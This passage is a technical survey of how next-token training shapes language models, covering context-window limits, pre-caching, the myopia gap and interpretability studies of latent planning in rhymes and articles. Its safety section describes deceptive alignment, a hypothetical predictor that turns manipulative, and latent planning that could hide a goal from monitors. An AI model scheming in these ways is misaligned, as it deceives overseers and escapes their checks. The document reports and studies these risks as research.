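If both sources start from two random bits, each pair of bits has a probability of one quarter at every later step under either source. The last two bits therefore give no evidence about which source is active. To check its latest prediction, the model would need three bits: the two it based the prediction on and the one that followed. If it keeps its original predictions, it is wrong every time against the opposite source, but if it hedges, it departs from the distribution it was supposed to preserve. Mohri and colleagues prove that, for a window half the game's length, every alternative model with the same window either differs from the original by more than 1/24 in total variation or has a regret above 1/24 on some sequence.

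A longer window restores the guarantee. With Δ extra tokens, the model can check Δ of its past predictions, and its worst-case regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/√Δ. The model predicts next tokens in both settings, so the impossibility comes from the window's length, not from next-token prediction. The theorem concerns worst-case opponents, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary text creates this problem.

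### What notes, summaries and retrieval can restore

Writing text back into the window can remove some of these limits. A one-token note recording the random bit makes its repeat predictable, and in the guessing game a running tally of scores could replace the missing history. However, a note has to be written before anyone knows what information will be needed. Suppose a text starts with 1,000 random bits and later asks for one of them, chosen at random. A note that stores 100 of the bits leaves an expected loss of 0.9 × ln 2, or 0.624 nats, and no other 100-bit note can achieve a lower expected loss.

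Structured text is easier to compress, but a complete summary of it can still be long. Sharan and colleagues cite cases in which a summary that keeps everything relevant to the future must be exponentially longer than the mutual information between past and future. A low average error with a short window therefore doesn't imply that a short summary could replace the rest of the text.

Retrieval keeps the original text, so nobody has to decide in advance what to save, but the search still depends on clues in the current window. If a passage uses a familiar word in a special sense defined 200 pages earlier, the nearby text may not show that a search is needed. Dividing a long document among several agents avoids relying on a single window, but the agents' results must then be merged. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), errors in this merging compounded as documents grew.

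*EdgeBench* (2026) compared versions of Claude Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 long tasks. Both could keep files and progress notes outside the window. The version with the longer window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve, so the files and notes did not fully replace direct access to earlier text.

These tools also leave the model's training unchanged. Retrieval can put the earthquake report back beside its summary, but the model may still give a familiar answer instead of the one in its input. In Ding and colleagues' test with altered passages, the input always contained the answer, but even the model trained with fewer cuts gave it only about half the time.

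## How later tokens shape earlier computation

The loss at each token also trains the computation at earlier positions in the context window. Take the text "The keys to the old cabinet are". Predicting "are" rather than "is" requires information that the subject is plural, which attention can fetch from the hidden state at "keys". If that hidden state doesn't record the plural clearly, the loss at "are" is higher, and the next update changes how the network processes words like "keys". The plural matters very little for predicting "to", the token right after "keys". Next-token training can therefore shape the computation at one position to help predict much later tokens, even though each loss term scores a single token.

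### The gradient across positions

The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate its sources by imagining that each position has its own copy of the parameters. Let θᵢ be the copy at position i, and let ℓⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Because of the causal mask, ℓⱼ depends only on the copies at positions 1 to j. In a real network all the copies are the same, so the gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients for the separate copies:

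∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with i running from 1 to n and j from i to n

For "The dog barked .", the sum has ten terms:

| Computation at | Loss on "The" | Loss on "dog" | Loss on "barked" | Loss on "." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | own prediction | later | later | later |
| The | none | own prediction | later | later |
| dog | none | none | own prediction | later |
| barked | none | none | none | own prediction |

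The diagonal terms, where j equals i, train each position for its own prediction, and the off-diagonal terms, where j is greater than i, train it to help later ones. A sequence of 1,024 tokens has 1,024 diagonal terms and 523,776 off-diagonal ones, but the diagonal terms are individually much stronger. In Pythia-410M, an open research model, Wu and colleagues found that the diagonal part of the gradient was larger than the off-diagonal part throughout training.

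The off-diagonal terms favor computation that prepares for later tokens, but they don't ensure that the network learns it. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, for example, teacher forcing allows a shortcut that makes this preparation unnecessary.

The architecture also limits what later positions can use. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below, so lower layers at later positions cannot use a result that first appears near the top of the network at an earlier position. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites an experiment on two-step questions in which models sometimes computed the first step in too late a layer for the remaining layers to complete the second. Feeding the result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

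### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

A hidden state can help later predictions for two reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that help only later predictions. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes for the present prediction that also happen to help later ones. The pair of attention heads that continues A B C A B with C relies on pre-caching, because what the first head stores at a position does little for the prediction there.

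To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues compare ordinary models with myopic ones, in which each position serves only its own prediction. Parameters θ̃ are myopic if θ = θ̃ minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

Here the earlier positions keep the parameters θ̃, and only the parameters at the current position can change. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same architecture can reach. A small gap means breadcrumbs are nearly sufficient.

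Wu and colleagues train a myopic model by cutting the off-diagonal gradients. Later positions still read earlier hidden states, but the gradient calculation treats those states as constants. Training on the loss at "are" can then improve how the model uses the hidden state at "keys", but not how it computes that state. They prove that this procedure leads to a myopic model under certain conditions, including a convex loss. Real networks don't meet those conditions, so the experiments give an estimate of the gap.

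They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model reads a random number xₙ and a switch, which is on with probability p. It must then output:

- sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if the switch is on
- xₙ if the switch is off

A two-layer transformer can compute sin(10xₙ) at every position in its first layer and add up the sines from the previous ten positions in its second. The sine of the current number can only help with later outputs. Without pre-caching, the network has to read ten numbers and compute all ten sines in its last layer. The table gives the error divided by p. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26. The second column gives the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine.

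| p | Chance the sine goes unused | Ordinary training | Gradients cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

With ordinary training, the network computed the sines in advance even when it would probably never use them. Linear probes could recover sin(10xₙ) from the hidden state after the first layer. They couldn't have computed it from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

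### How much language models prepare

The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 for the myopic model, which was trained with the gradients cut. A model that had no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a sequence and worse later on.

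A small gap could still hide a large trade-off, if the ordinary model lost accuracy on the present token but gained slightly more on later ones. To check, the researchers trained another model that read earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model and could devote all its computation to the present token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens barely reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the present one. These results favour the breadcrumbs explanation at this model size, although sequences of 64 tokens leave little room to prepare for distant tokens.

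The same architecture depended much more on pre-caching when doing arithmetic. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99% of answers entirely right, while the myopic model got 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped ordinary models, which could use those positions for computation, but hurt myopic ones, whose accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

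When Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, both normally and myopically (with the gradients cut), the gap between the two versions widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. The myopic versions started from ordinary checkpoints and had already learned to pre-cache, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be after myopic training from scratch. Earlier informal experiments trained four pairs of models from scratch, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, recalls that myopia did minimal harm to the smallest model and more as size increased, but gives no figures.

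If preparing for later tokens interferes with predicting the next one, separating the two tasks should lower the loss. Monea, Godey and colleagues tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) by inserting a special token after every real one. The model makes its predictions at the inserted tokens, whose hidden states soon become unavailable to later positions. The hidden states at real tokens remain available, so they can specialise in helping later predictions. This design lowered the loss by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 nats at 1.678 billion, compared with standard transformers trained on the same text.

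Part of that gain came from the extra computation. In a control model, the inserted tokens did both jobs, and its loss was 0.019 to 0.021 nats higher than the separated design's at every size. That difference is a fairer estimate of how much combining the jobs raises the loss, and it did not grow with model size.

### Tracing a feature to its training signal

The myopia gap measures the effect of pre-caching on the whole loss but doesn't identify which features pre-caching produces. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces individual features by dividing the gradient into three parts. For a hidden state at position i, the direct part comes from the prediction at that position, and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the hidden state. The shared part is the rest of the gradient, which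 doesn't pass through this hidden state but can still change it because every position uses the same parameters. For example, a network that learns to recognise plurals where they matter may recognise them everywhere.

The method requires two identical training runs. After the first, a linear probe finds the direction w that represents a feature in the finished model. The researchers then repeat the training from the same initial parameters, with the same data in the same order. At each update they measure the mismatch

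R = ½ (w·r − w·r*)²

where r is the current hidden state and r* is the one in the finished model. They calculate how much each part of the gradient reduces R, and add up the results over the whole run.

They applied this to a transformer trained on Othello moves. Some squares on a board don't affect which moves are legal next, so their contents don't help predict the next move. For these squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared influences were positive. The model represented these squares, but less accurately than squares that did affect the next legal moves. This helps explain why the Othello models that Vafa and colleagues studied relied mainly on legal next moves, even though probes can recover much of the board.

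In a small model trained on children's stories, cutting the off-diagonal gradients raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats. Probes for parts of speech and other grammatical features did about equally well with and without the cut, so the model could learn simple syntax without pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more for information about how far into the story a passage came, especially in the middle layers.

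Rofin and colleagues' gap of 0.76 nats, measured in a much smaller model, is six times the gap Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the two aren't directly comparable. The different texts and training lengths may account for some of the difference. Rofin and colleagues also cut the gradient slightly later in the attention calculation, so later losses couldn't train the weights that convert earlier hidden states into the form attention uses. In Wu and colleagues' version, later losses still trained those weights.

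### Pre-caching and look-ahead in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model twice would be too expensive, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B the researchers used interventions on the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many separate components, and removed one feature at a time. For each feature w, they compared the effects on later predictions with the effect on the immediate one:

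Q(w) = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

Each change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the feature. Across 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. One feature for the word "An" scored 0.011 because it affected almost only the prediction of the next token. A feature for class and method definitions in code scored highest. Features related to code and formal structure were unusually common at both extremes.

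Rofin and colleagues then tested whether high-Q features explain look-ahead, the finding that hidden states contain information about tokens several places ahead. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one and measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps used. The correlation with Q was negative at every distance, so features with mainly delayed effects contributed less to look-ahead than directly useful ones. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

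The evidence for this kind of look-ahead is strong, but it doesn't rule out planning. A feature recording that a bracket is open can affect much later predictions without identifying any of the next few tokens. Q describes only the finished model's behaviour, since the researchers could not trace how the model's features arose in training.

The task also affects how far ahead a model computes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models trained on text from artificial grammars, the computation before an output was related mainly to the next few tokens. In path-finding tasks, it carried comparatively more information about tokens further ahead.

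### What "myopic" means in AI safety

Safety researchers took an interest in myopia because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. A model with no concern for the future would have no reason to do this. But "myopic" has several meanings, and janus separates three:

| Property | What the model ignores | Does pretraining encourage it? |
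|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | The future altogether | No. Predicting a chess move may require working out the likely replies. |
| Prediction myopia | The accuracy of its later predictions | No. Off-diagonal gradients train earlier positions to help later ones. |
| Consequence-blindness | The effects of its own outputs | Yes, if the training text doesn't depend on those outputs. |

Wu and colleagues' gap concerns prediction myopia. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses "myopia" to mean a kind of consequence-blindness. A predictor that is myopic in this sense makes each output the best possible prediction and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. A model can lack prediction myopia and still be consequence-blind.

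Caspar Oesterheld, replying to janus, shows how later tokens can shape earlier computation, using a model with three parts. The first part reads the input x and passes a summary of it to the other two. The second predicts an answer z₁ from the summary, and the third predicts z₂ from the summary and the true z₁. If the summary has limited room, training may lower accuracy on z₁ to raise it on z₂. With unlimited capacity, this trade-off would be unnecessary.

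However, training does not reward the second part for putting extra information for the third part in its answer, because the third part receives the true z₁ whatever the second part outputs. Suppose z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89. The second part could answer 55.0000000000034, encoding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals so that the third part would only have to add 55 and 34. But the third part would still receive 55, and the extra digits would only make the prediction of z₁ worse.

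### Does prediction reward easy continuations?

The same reasoning applies to words. Suppose that half the texts with a certain beginning continue with A and then ten zeros, and the other half with B and then ten random bits. If the model gives A a probability of q and predicts everything after it as well as possible, its expected loss over the eleven tokens is:

½ (−ln q) + ½ (−ln(1 − q) + 10 ln 2)

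The loss on the random bits doesn't depend on q, because under teacher forcing half the texts contain them whatever the model predicts. The total loss is lowest at q = ½, and raising q to 0.9 adds 0.51 nats. If the later tokens instead followed the model's own choice, the random bits would appear with probability 1 − q. Raising q from ½ to 0.9 would then reduce the total loss from 4.16 to 1.90 nats, and training would favour A because it leads to easy text.

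An exact predictor's probabilities depend on later text, as in the accountant example, but through how often each continuation occurs, not how easy it is to predict. Murphy and Megan, who ran an early public test for myopia in 2022, suggest a way to check this. In the training data, "this" would be followed 9,999 times by ordinary words and once by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter a. A consequence-blind model should give the symbol a probability of one in 10,000 after "this", even though the text that follows the symbol is easy to predict.

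One objection is that a model may generalise in ways that training never rewarded. The forum post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* describes a hypothetical predictor in an interactive setting that learns to model its own interactions and starts giving manipulative answers. A commenter on the post replies that gradient descent penalises an inaccurate output even when that output would make later predictions easier. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* similarly argues that nothing in gradient descent pushes a learner with fixed data to consider the effects of its outputs.

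These replies are right about behaviour on the training text. But models with the same loss on that text could behave differently once their outputs affect their later inputs, and janus warns that a myopic training goal doesn't guarantee a myopic model. A consequence-blind model can also imitate people who plan, since it learns from text that such people wrote.

As in the accountant example, the loss penalizes small errors only weakly. Giving A a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5 adds just 0.005 nats, so an imperfect model could keep a slight preference for easy continuations, or equally for hard ones.

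A model's outputs may end up in the training data for its successors, which complicates the argument further. The text is still fixed during each training run, so the gradient doesn't reward a model for making the text easier to predict. But the outputs that people choose to publish influence what later generations of models learn to predict. janus considers it unclear how this feedback affects training.

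Feeding a model its own tokens during training, as scheduled sampling does, may teach it to cope better with its earlier choices. But the later loss doesn't train it to make different ones because, as *Controllable AI* points out, no gradient passes through the random choice of a token. That requires a training method that evaluates each choice by what follows from it.

### Rewarding whole outputs

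Reinforcement learning provides such a method. For an output y to a prompt x with reward R, the basic update, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, follows:

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model gave to each token it chose, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. If the reward R is above b, the update makes every token in the output more likely. Suppose answers starting with one phrase earn the reward nine times in ten, and answers starting with another earn it three times in ten. Training will raise the probability of the first phrase relative to the second, even if both are equally common in human text.

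*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) notes that widely used methods give every token in an output the same credit, regardless of what it contributed. This makes the training signal noisy, so training needs many outputs to distinguish an early choice that matters from tokens that merely appeared in successful answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives a small example in which a model learns to avoid a difficult continuation. A student model chooses among a, b and c twice and is trained to match a teacher's probabilities. The teacher's first choice is uniform, and after b or c the student can match the second choice exactly. After a, the teacher gives b a much higher probability than c, but the student's design forces it to give them equal probability, so the smallest mismatch it can reach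 there is ln 2.

If p is the student's probability of starting with a, the mismatch over sequences that the student itself generates is:

mismatch on the first choice + p ln 2

Updates that treat each step separately leave p at 1/3, because the first choice already matches the teacher's. Updates based on the whole sequence lower p to 1/5, which makes the first choice less accurate but means the student reaches the difficult position less often. Teacher forcing doesn't reward this kind of tradeoff.

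Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for writing words that make real text easier to predict. In *RLP* (2025), a model writes out reasoning before predicting the next token of an ordinary document, and the reward depends on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. The document stays fixed, but the model learns to choose the words in its reasoning for their effect on a later prediction.

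Further training also narrows what models write. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of continuations available at each step. Training models to be assistants typically reduced this number by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with human feedback got worse at predicting arbitrary documents. The models' answers to a given prompt also repeated the same phrases, which Li and colleagues interpret as implicit blueprints for long outputs. The narrowing is consistent with these models choosing early words to suit the whole answer, but a preference for familiar phrasing could also produce it.

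Murphy and Megan looked for such early choices directly by asking models to pick at random between a helpful sentence and a toxic one, labelled A and B in varying order. They measured only the probability of each label. Across 1,088 prompts, the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. Three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, favoured the helpful sentence's label.

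The labels are neutral, so the researchers first thought that the models must be anticipating the toxic words. They later realised that a model could avoid a label because it appeared next to toxic text in the prompt. Most of these InstructGPT models had also learned from human demonstrations and highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning. To test whether a model chooses a word to prepare for a later one, researchers have to change its representation of the later word and see whether the earlier choice changes, as they have since done with rhymes.

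## Choosing a word before writing the words that lead to it

In a rhyming couplet, only the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line, so couplets are a good test of whether a model chooses a later word before writing the words that lead to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it.

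Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise. To check, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that replaces the model's feed-forward parts with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". At the line break between the two lines, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

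When the researchers suppressed Claude's "rabbit" features at the line break, "habit" became a much more likely ending, and the rest of the line changed to suit it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, the final word changed only if they did so at the line break.

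In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

These results are causal evidence of planning, but only in selected cases, which Lindsey and colleagues call existence proofs. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed some of these features, or the model doesn't always plan. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment, because neither the model nor the transcoder is public.

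### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn the couplet experiment into a general test. A model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write text that prepares for it.

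In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the hidden state at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that information may stop the model from writing "Austin". This meets the forward condition. But "is" would follow "Texas" even if the model had not worked out the capital, so the backward condition fails, and pre-caching alone would explain this case.

A successful probe meets neither condition, because it shows only that the information is present.

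### "A" or "an" before a planned noun

The shortest plan covers two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen tested this case on Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which opens the accountant example.

The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers measured recall for each article, meaning how often a model predicted the article when it was required. Recall for "a" was above 0.8 at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.8, and the two smallest models always predicted "a".

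The small models failed even though they could produce the answer. In a similar task, the prompt says there were 5 dogs but 4 of them left, and the model has to continue "Now there". Small models wrote "are" instead of "is", then correctly wrote "1". Every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the right verb.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that promote "an". Setting noun features like these to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a". The noun features seem to matter mainly when the model has to override its usual choice of "a".

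Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together, by boosting the noun features while holding all later features fixed. The effect was much smaller and hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through the intermediate features. The model could instead be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models used the same kind of mechanism.

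An exact predictor could give "an" the right probability without selecting a noun, but there is some evidence that these models do select one. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases, writing phrases like "a accountant" that hardly ever occur in real text. They suggest that the planned noun sometimes overrides the grammar, but poor sensitivity to the article would cause the same error.

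Results in other languages were mixed. Chinese nouns need particular measure words, roughly like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping the noun features between sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. In Spanish, recall for the article "la" never exceeded 0.6, and the researchers found few planning features.

### Couplets in the Qwen models

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen models 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme, but usually by a different method from Claude's. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed attention back to the end of the first line, which supplied the rhyming sound in time for the last word.

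To test forward planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition.

The wording of the second line changed too. To test whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from each version of the line and asked the model, still steered towards the new rhyme, to supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the new wording. They conclude that the models do little backward planning for couplets.

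The models showed signs of shorter plans. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted this feature during a simple children's story, the model wrote that a girl "saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of such attempts produced the chosen word in a coherent sentence with wording adapted to it.

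### Where models keep the rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for Claude's line-break mechanism in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break. The largest model in each family had a clear signal there, stronger than at the first word of the second line, even though the rhyme was on average eight tokens away.

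They then patched hidden states between lines with different rhymes, for example from a line ending in "fear" into an otherwise identical line ending in "fright". A successful patch made the model continue with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position.

| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Line break replaced |
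|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing everything at the last word is much like changing the word itself, so the high rates in the middle column don't show planning. The line break is more informative because it is the same token in both poems, so any information it carries about the rhyme must have come from earlier positions.

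Only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, depended on that information. Patching the line break at layer 33 alone redirected 63% of rhymes. Patching the last word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Transferring only what these heads had carried from the rhyme word to the line break redirected 57% of rhymes, about 90% of the effect of patching the line break itself. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%.

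Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about location in a larger steering study, *What's the Plan?*, which tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between hidden states for two rhymes and added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word steered the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone can't explain the difference, since a 9-billion-parameter model used the line break while Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did not.

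In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature at the line break made the models start the new line with that word in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme unchanged. In Claude, the same kind of intervention had changed the last word of the line.

Jacopin had selected features by the words they directly promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. A final test therefore patched the whole hidden state at the line break in every layer. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Jacopin takes this to limit how far the Claude result generalises, not to refute it.

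### Why probes and interventions disagree

In several models, probes detected information about the rhyme at the line break, but the models didn't use it there. A simple explanation is that the line break picks up this information by attending to the rhyming word, while later positions attend to that word directly. Changing the information at the line break would then have no effect on the rhyme.

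A probe can also rely on regularities in the text. Hanna and Ameisen repeated an experiment in which models read the first sentence of a story and then introduce an animal. In one Llama model, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal well, with an F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the hidden states at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, that different animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases. The wording before the animal also didn't suggest a particular one, since many animals could be "small" and "curious".

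Interventions can also miss a plan that is spread over several positions. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma 3 27B to either the last word or the line break, the model still rhymed well. Its rhyming broke down only when they blocked both. Ma and Rui acknowledge the opposite risk, that an inserted hidden state might affect the output even if the model doesn't normally use that information during generation.

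### Disagreement over backward planning

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with 1 billion parameters or more, while Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning for couplets even in models with 14 billion. Much of the disagreement comes from how they tested for planning.

In one example from Maar and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "brick" by writing that a house stood for years, "enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "rain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain". To check whether the words before the rhyme help lead to it, they removed the first line and the final word, then asked the unsteered model to complete the rest. In every model, the word it supplied belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to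 the rhyme they had been steered towards about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it supplied the last word. The steering alone pushed the model towards the rhyme, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues' test removes this push and is probably more sensitive, but it can't distinguish planning a whole line from preparing a short phrase near its end. For example, a model that writes "sun and" just before "rain" would pass. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that accounted for most of the steering effect usually mattered only towards the end of the line. There is good evidence that small models prepare for a rhyme over a short range, but it doesn't show that they organise a whole line around it.

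Maar and colleagues also steered models' short answers to questions, for example from "elephant" towards "whale". This shifted the choice between "an" and "a" in all 23 models, even though the small Qwen models in Hanna and Ameisen's test never predicted "an". These results are compatible because a model that usually gets the article wrong can still show backward planning through a small change in how often it writes "an".

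Another experiment tested whether the steering affected the answer itself or only the word before it. Gemma 3 27B had to say how many keys were left after 4 of 7 were lost. Steering it at the question mark towards the answer "1" produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the model's representation of the number as well as its choice of verb.

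### How far ahead, and how many options

In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes could decode rhymes just as far ahead in poems, where the form made a particular later word important.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* reports a similar contrast between artificial grammars and path-finding, but uses mutual information instead of probes. The researchers compressed a small model's hidden states into short codes, then measured how much information the codes for a prompt contained about the model's state at each later prediction. In the grammar task, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On short paths from a start to a goal, the codes contained more information about the second intermediate step than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked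 back from the goal.

Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate steps in common. When the model gave one correct path, its earlier computation still contained more information about the other correct path than about the decoy, by a ratio of 7.6 to 1 for four-step paths and 1.45 to 1 for six-step paths. The model had therefore retained information about an answer it didn't give, much as Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit". However, mutual information, like a probe, doesn't show that the model used this information.

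The researchers also trained models to predict several future tokens at once, which is called multi-token prediction. The corresponding ratios were 6.29 and 1.82, and across all the tasks they found no consistent difference from next-token training.

A measured horizon can also grow because the text becomes more predictable. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), models generated a series of random samples. Information about future tokens fell sharply with distance but increased as the model's earlier samples accumulated in the context. The increase may partly reflect a model settling into a pattern that its own output has made easier to continue. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that the horizon is mostly short within written reasoning too.

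### Whether "planning" is the right word

In everyday use, planning means working out the steps towards a goal, often after comparing alternatives. Most of these experiments show only that a representation of a later word influences the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found that their "planning features" represent the later word and aren't specialised for planning. They also found that articles and couplets rely on different mechanisms. Maar and colleagues likewise found that rhymes and answers to questions rely on different attention heads.

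Some sceptics argue that a system can't be doing principled reasoning if it spends a constant amount of time on each token. Maar and colleagues reply that models may still plan in simpler, heuristic ways. They point out that people are often poor at planning in general but still plan ahead when they speak.

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, "planning" fairly describes Claude's choice of "rabbit" and the larger Qwen models' choice between "a" and "an". For most of the Qwen couplets the word is misleading, because the model mainly retrieves a rhyme near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen studied latent planning partly because a model might use it to pursue a hidden goal without writing anything suspicious. They found little complex planning in these models, but recommend monitoring for it as models grow.

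### What the differences imply about next-token training

All of these models began with next-token training, so this objective can't by itself explain why some of them use the line break and others don't. The objective allows the mechanism, since steering at the line break also worked in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. But a model can also do without it, because the rhyming word stays in the context window. The model can retrieve the word at the end of the line and gains little by copying it elsewhere first. Ma and Rui don't establish what makes Gemma 3 27B different.

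Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because the model needs a separate way of preparing for each kind of word. Training may develop it only after simpler ways to lower the loss run out, starting with common cases such as articles. Even for articles, the potential gain is limited. Suppose a model ignored the upcoming noun and always gave "an" a probability of 23%, which is the word's overall frequency in the test set. Its average loss at the article would be 0.54 nats, compared with zero for a model that always predicted the correct article with certainty. Teacher forcing would then supply the correct article, so the poor prediction would not make the model's prediction of the noun worse.

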